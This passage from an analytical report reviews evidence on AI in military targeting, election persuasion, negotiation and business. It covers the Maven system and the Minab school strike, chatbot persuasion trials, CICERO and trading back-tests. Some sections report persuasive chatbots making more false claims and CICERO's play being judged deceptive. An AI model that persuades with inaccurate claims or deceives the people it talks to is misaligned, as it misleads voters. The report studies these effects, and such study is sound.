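AI's overall contribution to the campaign is even harder to determine. The United States also had stealth bombers, cruise missiles and an ally fighting beside it, and nobody can observe the same war without Maven. Epic Fury is therefore weak evidence for or against Hendrycks and colleagues' prediction that a military without AI would be no match for one with it. Testing that prediction would take a war between forces that were similar except in their use of AI.

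Records may be too poor for even a rough comparison of strikes with and without AI. The US command for the Middle East told Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, that it had no way of knowing whether AI had helped select the target in a strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi. If commanders don't know which strikes involved AI, they can't tell whether it makes errors more or less common. The Brennan Center, a policy institute, finds that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

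### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The site had once been part of a military compound, and the American targeting database still listed it as one. An intelligence analyst had reportedly noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system not linked to that database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*.

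Early reports played down the role of AI. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* quoted sources who blamed people, and in March officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Bloomberg later reported that Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI was one of several causes. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software was to blame.

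Speed also seems to have mattered. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, citing Bloomberg, reports that before the attack on Iran, staff used Maven to do in minutes much of the work of listing proposed targets, which could take hours in earlier conflicts. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that look for civilians near targets, and nobody from those teams reviewed the site. The check would not have been difficult, because the school operated openly, satellite images showed a playground, and a search of Iranian business listings turned it up.

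The reports do not show that an AI system chose the school on its own, and the false entry in the database predated the war. A staff without Maven might have struck the same building. But it could hardly have prepared as many targets in the time available, and with fewer targets it would have been more likely to check each one properly. The administration created much of the time pressure by ordering an overwhelming first assault, and Maven made it possible to carry out that order without more people. This particular target did not require a quick decision, since the school was a fixed building that had been separate from the compound for years.

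AI can also do some of the checking. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the function told Bloomberg that it had already found some. Such a tool reduces the time needed for review, but it can only check the data it receives, so it would have missed the analyst's note while the note was in an unconnected system.

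As of October 2026, the Pentagon had not released its full report, and officials planned to hold it back until after the November elections. Most of this account therefore comes from anonymous sources.

### Wargames as a substitute for an enemy

A wargame can include an opponent that reacts, which the DASH accounts leave out. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that in November 2025 the Air Force asked companies for software in which AI agents represent every entity in a wargame and respond to events in real time. The agents could play against each other, against people or on a team with people. Researchers could use such software to run many games between a staff with an AI adviser and a staff without one, and other games in which AI alone commands one side.

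The result would depend heavily on how the simulated enemy behaves. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, says that the service plans to use the same AI tools on both sides, but that it does not really know how to model the fog of war, even for its own forces, and that adversaries may think differently. If similar models advise one side and play the other, the adviser may predict its opponent far better than it would predict a foreign general. This kind of advantage mattered in Shoresh and Loewenstein's chess simulation, where the only manager that still improved on the strongest engines had access to the opponent's program.

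Such a game should also measure escalation. A staff that strikes within minutes leaves the other government less time to signal that it wants to stop. If the scoring ends with the battle, a decision that wins the battle but widens the war counts as a success. To compare AI advice with the choices of human experts, researchers would need to record how often each escalates from the same position. They would also need to repeat the test for every new model, since the results for one may not apply to the next.

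### Munitions, forces and political aims

Bombers, cruise missiles, fighters and one-way attack drones carried out the strikes on Iran, according to HSToday's *Algorithmic Warfare in the Iran Conflict*. Faster planning does not produce more of these weapons. Suppose a force has 2,000 missiles, can launch 200 a day and needs one for each target. An adviser that finds 1,000 targets a day cannot raise the number of daily strikes above 200. It can help the force choose the best 200, but that is a gain in judgement rather than speed, and the launch rate mainly determines how much time there is to choose. If the force acquires more launchers but no more missiles, it runs out of missiles sooner.

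Information also fails to protect people who lack defences. On 1 March 2026, an undetected Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. In CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, witnesses say that nobody had fortified the post against drones, although soldiers had seen intelligence before the war that placed it on an Iranian target list. The Army's investigators concluded that "every effort was made" to prevent loss of life. If the witnesses are right, the warning came in plenty of time, and the post needed concrete and air defence.

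Political aims are even further from what the trials tested. Maven can rank command posts by importance, but people have to decide whether destroying them serves the purpose of the war. The campaign killed Iran's Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. Governments have weeks or months to decide what terms to accept and when to stop fighting, and saving 18 minutes on a plan does not help them choose.

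## Persuasion, negotiation and election campaigns

Anyone who wants to decide what terms a government accepts first has to win elections, raise money and strike deals. An AI chatbot can help by talking to voters directly, which counts as AI acting alone because nobody reviews its messages before voters read them. An AI system can also advise campaign staff, who then decide what to say and whom to contact, or advise someone already in office on bills, budgets or treaties.

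Researchers have measured how chatbots affect voters in experiments with tens of thousands of people. They have also tested parts of campaign advice, such as messages that AI writes or tailors to the reader. Advice to office-holders is much harder to evaluate, because a law may take years to show results and people disagree about which results are good. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) describes legislators using AI to collect input from constituents and hold large citizen assemblies, but these examples don't show whether the legislators make better decisions as a result.

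### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled, well-paid human persuaders. In four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people had text conversations with either a person or an AI model, without being told which. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

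The human persuaders were skilled and had a financial incentive to try hard. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The best could win £1,000. The 19 canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm, had typically held around 10,000 such conversations, and earned £140 an hour.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
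|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI models moved people by about 13 points on average, and no individual human persuader in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above that average. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

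Much of the AI's lead seems to come from speed and volume, as it did with the military planning tools. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it made about 12 claims and tied with them. The AI's lead might be smaller in speech, which these experiments did not test, because a canvasser can talk about as fast as a voter can listen.

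They also compare AI alone with unassisted people, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting so that no one could use AI-generated text. The closest the researchers came to testing assistance was coaching 43 of the debaters, who returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. Afterwards these debaters made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. They trailed the AI by 6.0 points before coaching and 4.1 points after it, each time compared with the AI in the same experiment.

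Advice during the conversation might help more than coaching beforehand. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one of two people discussing a divisive issue an assistant that suggested messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation as better, and both sides became more willing to let opponents express their views. Policy positions did not change. But the suggestions were meant to improve the conversation, so the trial provides little evidence about an assistant built to win the argument.

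In the fourth of the 2026 experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence. Participants were donating real money, but giving away a bonus they had just received is easier than signing up for a monthly payment.

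When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, most of the effect on attitudes had gone. Among the 2,782 people who rated the proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's remaining lead of 1.5 points was statistically significant. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. A campaign would therefore need to hold these conversations shortly before the vote, or possibly repeat them, though these experiments did not test whether repetition makes the effect last.

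### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The evidence that volume matters goes back to *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), in which 19 language models argued about 707 issues with 76,977 British adults. Models told to provide facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less persuasive than facts.

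Training also made models more persuasive. In one method, a second model was trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies would change someone's mind. It then picked the best of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. This raised a small open model's effect from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Ten times as much computing power for the underlying model added only 1.6 points. A poorly funded campaign could therefore get most of the persuasiveness of an expensive model, at least by the standards of early 2025.

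Tailoring arguments to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results cast doubt on the value of using AI to tailor a campaign's messages, but they don't cover the choice of whom to contact. A campaign saves money if it stops texting people who will never vote for its candidate, however it words its messages.

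AI can also help by drafting messages for people to approve and send. In three experiments with 4,829 participants, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*) found that AI-written messages changed attitudes, even on polarised issues such as an assault weapons ban. In the 2025 British experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message it had written. The message therefore had about 70% of the conversation's effect (1/1.41), and a campaign can show it to people who would never talk to a chatbot.

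More persuasive models were often less truthful. Across the British experiments, 81% of the AI's checkable claims were rated accurate. But for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share fell to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent evidence did not make it more persuasive. Audiences seem to rarely notice. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied. False claims may still hurt a campaign later if a journalist or an opponent obtains the conversations.

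Advice about how to persuade also goes out of date or fails to carry over between models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the same fact-heavy instructions, and GPT-4.1's persuasive effect dropped from about 17 percentage points to 13.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had AI models argue for one of the two leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, roughly four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger. Models arguing for right-wing candidates made more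 inaccurate claims, even though the researchers had told all the models to be truthful. A 3.9-point move on a preference scale is a much smaller effect than 3.9% of voters changing sides, since most people who warm slightly to a candidate will still vote for the other one.

### From a conversation to a vote

Changing what people think may require different methods from getting them to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could get people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with the AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Telling the models to use many facts was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. Most of the extra signatures came from people who already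 supported the cause.

In the two experiments, a method's effect on attitudes did not correlate with its effect on signing. But with only 15 combinations of model and instructions in one experiment and eight strategies in the other, they could have missed a moderate correlation. The different results for fact-heavy instructions are better evidence that a campaign trying to raise turnout among its supporters should not just copy the methods that change attitudes.

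A bigger obstacle is getting people to listen at all. Participants in these experiments were paid to take part, and in the candidate study they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, which Nature Asia (2025) gives as a reason for caution. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried recruiting people outside a survey by advertising a political chatbot on Meta's platforms and offering a dollar for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (just under 1%) wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

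The same researchers estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertising. This comparison favours the chatbot because the researchers assumed that a chatbot would have its full experimental effect in a real campaign, a lasting gain of about 5 percentage points, but that an advertisement would have only 1% of its experimental effect. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they consulted. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7 per voter, far cheaper than the chatbot.

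They support their low figure with a 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman, which found that campaign contact in general elections has minimal persuasive effects. But if real campaigns weaken the effect of advertisements that much, they probably weaken the effect of chatbots too.

Newer chatbots may be more persuasive than campaign advertisements. The 2025 study found the two about equally persuasive among people who saw one or the other. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues tested later models on immigration policy, and the chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for an advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. A conversation takes much longer, so part of the difference may come from the extra time spent on the subject.

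Opponents also reply, which they could not do in these experiments. If the other side sends human persuaders to the same voters, the AI's advantage is its lead over them, which was about 5 points on the day in the 2026 experiments and 1.5 points months later. If the other side sends a similar chatbot, that lead may disappear. Opponents can also accuse the AI of political bias. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they saw it as politically biased.

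Once people are talking to an AI, disclosing that it is one seems to have little effect on how persuasive it is. In the 2025 American study, a chatbot that introduced itself as a human was no more persuasive than one that introduced itself as an AI. People may still dislike being contacted by an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) asked people in the US and UK to imagine being contacted by a campaign through a person or a chatbot, and reports a penalty for using AI.

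### Campaigns in 2025 and 2026

No published study appears to compare campaigns that used AI with similar campaigns that did not. The available evidence is mostly figures from the companies selling the tools. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes how the texting services work. A person usually writes the first message, and the AI takes over when a voter answers. One vendor, Vector Political, said it had sent two and a half million texts in 2026 and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one for every 100 texts. Another, Convos, had worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more than a hundred in 2026.

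Convos also worked on the 2026 race for a seat on Wisconsin's Supreme Court. A Democratic-aligned group hired it to text more than a million voters, and over 10,000 conversations followed in less than three weeks, according to Deseret News (2026). The group's candidate, Chris Taylor, won by a large margin, so she would very probably have won without it.

By a rough calculation, the chatbot may have contributed little. If each conversation had the lasting 5-point effect that the American researchers assumed, 10,000 conversations would yield about 500 votes. But the texts also reached some 990,000 people who didn't start a conversation, and many voters find political texts irritating. Losing the vote of just one in 2,000 of these people would roughly cancel the gain.

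The clearer benefit is saved labour. If the conversations had lasted 14 minutes each, as in the British experiments, answering them by hand would have taken about 2,300 hours, or roughly 20 people working full time for three weeks. The saving helps small campaigns most, because a rich one could have hired the 20 people. But using chatbots adds a new risk. Nathan Rifkin, who runs a texting company for progressive groups, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to say horrific things, and the chatbot may be speaking in the candidate's voice.

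Experts told Javaid that Republicans had adopted AI faster than Democrats. Schneier on Security's *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025) had predicted such a gap and argued that it could give one party a "systematic advantage". The November results will not be a good test of whether it does, because campaigns that adopt AI also differ from other campaigns in money, candidates and districts.

A campaign could run a proper test cheaply. It would text everyone as usual, then randomly assign each voter who replies to the chatbot or a volunteer. Detecting a 5-point difference with 80% power would take about 1,600 voters per group, and a 1.5-point difference about 17,000. Randomising the first text instead would be a mistake. With only 1% of recipients starting a conversation, a 5-point effect would shrink to 0.05 points across everyone texted, and detecting that would take about 16 million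 people per group. Because ballots are secret, the campaign would have to ask voters how they voted, and not all of them would answer. Vendors also have little reason to publish a disappointing result, and Javaid reports that their clients prefer not to be named.

### AI agents that bargain with each other

In negotiation the other side has to agree, so an adviser that pushes for too much can leave its client without a deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) describes a large competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents that then bargained with each other. The MIT researchers had GPT-4.5 score each set of instructions for warmth and dominance. Warmth was a crucial factor in success. Dominant agents claimed more value in the deals they made, but dominance had no significant effect on other outcomes.

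The value of warmth in a negotiation depends on how many deals fall through. Suppose a tough agent gets 60% of the value of each deal but closes only 65% of its negotiations, while a friendly one gets 50% and closes 90%. The tough agent averages 39% of the available value and the friendly one 45%, so comparing only completed deals would wrongly favor the tough agent.

The scores are correlations, and people who wrote warm instructions may have written better ones in other ways. Warmth may also work unusually well on language models, because developers train them to be agreeable. A human opponent might take a friendly agent's concessions and offer nothing in return.

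People in this competition chose the AI systems' instructions but none of their offers, so it compares AI systems with each other. People did bargain in the chip-trading game described earlier, but all of them had access to AI. In a trial using the board game Diplomacy, some people negotiated with AI advice and others without it.

### CICERO as player and adviser

Diplomacy players who cannot cooperate do badly, because early in the game nobody is strong enough to win alone. CICERO, which Meta introduced in 2022, handled this by planning its moves and messages together. A model trained on human games predicted what each player would do, based on the board and the conversation so far. A planning algorithm then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions while staying close to how people play, since human allies might not cooperate with a partner whose moves made no sense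 to them. A language model received CICERO's planned move and the desired move for its partner, and wrote a message to fit both. Filters removed messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much. When a reply arrived, CICERO revised its predictions and planned again.

In an online league, CICERO scored more than twice the human players' average and finished in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It was unclear how much of this success came from talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) tried to find out by having people play with CICERO and mark the messages they thought were deceptive. It found that the program was better at winning than at cooperating.

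In Gu and colleagues' Diplomacy experiment, players who received CICERO's advice on both moves and messages gained the most territory. The program updated its advice whenever a player sent a message, and it could suggest whom to write to as well as what to write. Over the twelve games, it offered more than 4,300 pieces of advice on messages and 3,600 on moves. Both novices and veterans accepted the advice on moves more readily. The gain may therefore come largely from better tactics, with players still doing most of the negotiating, so it is weaker evidence about AI advice in real negotiations than it first appears.

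Players can also learn from an AI system without consulting it during a game. Meta's Diplodocus played a version of Diplomacy without conversation, and it often abandoned areas that people consider vital to seize others that were easier to defend. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop CICERO, suspects that experienced players could improve their average results by copying this strategy. But he hates the idea of throwing away a game he would otherwise do well in, even if the strategy helped him in others. If he is right about the average, the strategy suits a party leader less than someone who plays many games, because one lost election could end the leader's career.

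## Business decisions and company performance

Companies set prices and choose suppliers far more often than party leaders fight elections, so a small gain from AI advice has many more chances to add up. For a company to take business from its rivals this way, the advice has to improve its managers' decisions, those decisions have to raise output or lower costs, and enough of the gain has to reach profits or customers. Researchers know most about whether AI advice improves decisions, because they can randomly choose who gets AI tools. They know least about whether it helps companies take business from rivals, because market shares can take years to shift.

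### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, recruited from May 2023. A random half could message an adviser built on GPT-4 over WhatsApp, and the others received business guides. Only one entrepreneur mentioned a guide when describing changes to the business, so in practice the trial compared AI-assisted owners with unassisted ones. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

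Over the next two months, access to the adviser had no detectable average effect on revenue and profit (0.05 standard deviations, interval −0.06 to 0.16). But owners whose businesses had performed above the median beforehand gained about 15%, while those below the median lost about 8%. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, puts the loss at nearly 10% and says only that the stronger owners "may have" gained. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because the interval for the gain just includes zero.

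Strong and weak owners asked similar questions and received similar answers, averaging about two dozen suggestions each, but they carried out different ones. Weak owners with the adviser were more likely to cut prices or pay for advertising (about 51% mentioned one or the other, against 39% of those without it). Strong owners picked ideas that suited their own business, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new car-wash detergent.

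In the Diplomacy and medical experiments, advice mostly helped the weaker participants. Those advisers proposed a move or a diagnosis for a problem that someone had already defined, whereas the Kenyan owners had to decide which of many suggestions to try. Owners who can't tell good suggestions from bad ones benefit only if the average suggestion is better than what they would have done anyway. A price cut that attracts no new customers, for example, is worse than doing nothing. Newer models would probably give better advice than GPT-4 did, but if a model has only the information the owner types in, the owner would still have to do much of the work of choosing between suggestions.

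### Start-ups that learned where to use AI

*Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports a larger effect from a trial with 515 fast-growing start-ups. A randomly chosen group saw case studies of how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. The rest attended workshops on general business practice.

| Outcome | Start-ups shown the case studies, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
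| Uses of AI discovered | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Likelihood of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside capital | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labour | Unchanged |

Every start-up in the trial received AI models, credits to run them and technical training, according to the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard's *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* The revenue figure therefore measures the value of knowing where to use AI, not the advantage of using AI over not using it. Krakowski and colleagues' chess study similarly found that some people did persistently better than others even when everyone had an engine.

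The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so the typical start-up may have gained much less than the average. One start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 during the ten-week programme. In a group of about 250 firms, that result alone adds about $160 to average revenue, which is a large amount if most of the others have barely begun to sell. Ten weeks is also too short to show which firms survive.

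### Stock analysts against an AI analyst

In investment, unlike in most business decisions, every forecast can be checked against market prices, and the people on the other side of each trade are also trying to make money.

Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, built an "AI analyst" from several machine-learning models. It used company filings and data on industries and the economy to predict share prices a year ahead, without seeing any human forecasts. *Why Man + Machine Adds Up to Better Stock Picks* (Maryland Smith Research, 2024) reports that, in the published results for 2001 to 2018, the AI beat human analysts on 54.5% of predictions, a systematic but far from decisive advantage. The AI did best when a company had published a lot of information, while analysts did best with companies that were in financial distress or whose value lay in intangible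 assets such as research.

When the researchers also gave the AI the analysts' forecasts, the combined model beat the AI alone on 55.8% of predictions in the 2022 draft. In the published version, the combined model also avoided about 90% of the analysts' extreme errors and 40% of the AI's. This shows that the analysts knew things the AI didn't. But software made the final predictions, so the results don't show whether an analyst who receives the AI's forecast would do equally well.

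Cao and colleagues came closer to testing AI-assisted people by studying the effect of new data that need machine learning to process, such as satellite images of shops' car parks. After such data became available for a company, the analysts who covered it improved relative to the AI analyst, mainly at brokerages that had hired AI specialists. Some of that improvement may come from the data rather than the AI, and brokerages that hire AI specialists may have better analysts anyway.

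IR Magazine's *From man versus machine to man plus machine* reports that a portfolio based on disagreements between the AI and the analysts would have earned an abnormal return of 8% to 14% a year. Ed deHaan and colleagues at Stanford and Boston College used an AI to adjust the holdings of about 3,300 US mutual funds once a quarter from 1990 to 2020. Walsh (2025), in *An AI Analyst Made 30 Years of Stock Picks*, reports that the managers had beaten their benchmarks by $2.8 million a quarter, and that the AI's changes would have added another $17.1 million. The AI beat 93% of the managers. It did just as well when it built a portfolio from scratch, so starting from the managers' choices apparently didn't help it.

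Both portfolios are back-tests, meaning the researchers applied a strategy to past prices and calculated what it would have earned. DeHaan's AI used only public information, but it used modern techniques that competing investors didn't have at the time. Suzie Noh, one of the researchers, told Walsh that much of the advantage would disappear if every investor used the tool.

### How knowledge of the future gets into back-tests

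Language models add a further problem, because their training data may cover the period whose prices they are supposed to predict. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives the example of Kodak, whose shares soared in July 2020 after news of a government loan to make drug ingredients. A model whose training data includes both the announcement and the next day's coverage can "predict" the rise from memory. According to *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026), one team found that GPT-4o could recall closing values of the S&P 500 share index to within 1% for dates in its training period, but made far larger errors for later dates.

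*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured this effect by asking a recent OpenAI model, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022. The model got the direction right 75% of the time, while always guessing the more common direction would have been right 53% of the time.

Careless handling of dates can create the same illusion even when memory plays no part. Suppose a company announces good results at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. A back-test that matches news to prices by calendar date will let the strategy buy at the 16:00 price, before the news existed. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good headlines and bets against it after bad ones. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date, but lost 0.07% when each headline appeared only at its publication time and the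 rule could trade only from the next morning.

Hindsight can also affect the choice of stocks. An equal investment in each of the 56 large companies in Wang's test would have returned 40% in 2020, compared with 17% for the S&P 500. The higher return isn't evidence of skill, because the list consists of companies that are large today, which investors in 2020 could not have identified.

### What happens without hindsight

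Most of the advantage of language-model traders disappears once these leaks are closed. *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a test on prices from March to July 2025, after the models' training had ended. Most of the models failed to beat buying the stocks and holding them. Wang ran six small and mid-sized models 91 times over three market periods, and no run earned a statistically significant return beyond what its exposure to the market and common investment styles explained. The models chose stocks with good news, but earned as much when Wang removed the headlines.

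*LiveTradeBench* (2025) calls live trading the most faithful test because it removes the risk of leaks. The live results are a little more favourable to AI. In *When Agents Trade* (2025), AI agents often beat a buy-and-hold strategy, but their results varied widely and no agent did best on every asset.

But live tests need a very long time to separate skill from luck. Suppose AI advice really adds 2 percentage points a year to a fund's return, and luck moves the fund's return relative to the market by a typical 10 points a year. After T years, the average annual return has a standard error of 10/√T. The gain reaches two standard errors when:

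2 = 2 × 10/√T, so T = 100 years

It would take 16 years to distinguish a 5-point gain from luck. In a 50-day live test, luck alone would typically move the result by about 4.5 points. Researchers can reduce the time needed by following many funds at once, but this helps less when the funds hold similar stocks, because chance then affects their returns in similar ways.

All these trading agents worked without humans, so their results are weak evidence about fund managers who take AI advice. The evidence on real funds is mixed. *AI Adoption, Mutual Fund Short-Termism, and Real Investment* (Huang and You, 2026) cites one study in which funds that advertised more AI jobs outperformed others, but only in stocks with a large volume of public information. The paper's own research covers US mutual funds from 2010 to 2023. After a fund hired managers with AI expertise, its trades anticipated company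 earnings over the next year better than before, but anticipated earnings two to three years ahead less well. AI may therefore change how far ahead a fund tries to predict, as well as how well it predicts.

### From more code to more customers

Software is one of the few industries where researchers can follow a gain from one stage of production to the next. Randomised trials show that AI helps at the first stage, writing code. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three trials with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. Developers who were given AI code suggestions completed 26% more tasks, although the margin of error runs from about 6% to 46%.

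Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, as they adopted successive generations of AI tools. For developers who adopted all of them, up to agents that work without supervision, the estimated effects were:

| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
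| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

A 180% increase in commits therefore became a 30% increase in releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to people, who still have to review the code and decide what to ship. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort with a measure called the elasticity of substitution. It is 0 when the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and they put it at 0.25. If AI output A and human effort H both start at 1 and count equally, final output Y at one stage is then:

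Y = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling AI output (A) raises Y by 21%. Multiplying A by ten raises Y by just under 26%, and even unlimited AI output would not raise it by more than 26%. To increase Y further, the company has to review faster, hire more reviewers or let AI do the reviewing. Review time limits the speed of military planning in the same way.

Further gains are lost between release and use. Demirer and colleagues also examined the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores and the software site SourceForge. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four marketplaces. A growing share never reaches even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or customers may not have found them yet.

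These estimates do not come from a randomised trial. They also leave out software that companies write for their own use, and a better internal tool could cut costs without appearing in an app store.

### From output to profit

A real saving from AI can look small in a company's accounts. Suppose a firm has revenue of 100, costs of 90 and a profit of 10, and spends 9 of those costs on software development. If AI cuts the cost of producing the same releases by about 23%, the firm saves about 2.1, provided that it reduces its spending on developers. If the AI tools cost 1, profit rises from 10 to about 11.1. If a rival with the same tools then forces the firm to cut its prices by just over 1%, the gain disappears.

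*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap between personal and company results in McKinsey's survey of 1,719 managers and employees. Of the respondents who use AI at work, 80% said it had made them more productive and about 50% said it helped them make better decisions. Only 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to their company's earnings before interest and taxes, compared with 39% the previous year (PPC Land, *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption*). About 6% reported a significant impact of at least 5% of earnings, the same share as the year before. Yet the share of AI-using organisations that were expanding AI across the whole enterprise rose from 38% to 44%.

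These answers are opinions, and a manager cannot observe what the company would have earned without AI. People may overrate their own productivity, and finance departments may overlook gains scattered across many teams. The unchanged 37% is a share of companies, so it would not show whether gains are growing at companies that already benefit. Still, if AI advice regularly gave companies a large advantage, more of them should be able to see it in their accounts by now.

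### Why adopters may have been better already

A simple comparison of companies with and without AI could show a large gap in growth even if AI had no effect, because well-run companies may be more likely to adopt it. Suppose half of all companies are well run and grow by 10% a year, while the rest grow by 2%. If 60% of the well-run companies adopt AI but only 20% of the others do, adopters will grow by 8% a year on average and non-adopters by 4.7%.

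Companies and funds that use AI differ from those that don't. In the McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue said their company was scaling up AI agents, compared with 22% from smaller ones. Huang and You found that funds using AI were larger and held more securities than other funds. The bias can also make AI look less effective than it is, for instance if companies turn to AI because they are struggling.

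Random assignment solves this problem because chance determines who gets the AI. A large company can also randomise within its own business. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes experiments in which an online retailer did this with millions of users and products. Such an experiment can show how much AI adds to the company's sales, but not whether the extra sales came from rivals.

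When researchers cannot randomly assign AI, they can pair each adopter with a similar non-adopter and compare how much each changes. Huang and You matched funds on their size, age, trading activity and number of holdings before adoption. Trading activity then rose by about a third at the funds that adopted AI and did not change significantly at the matched funds. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the two groups, but it fails if adopters were already improving faster for another reason, such as a new chief executive who also favoured AI.

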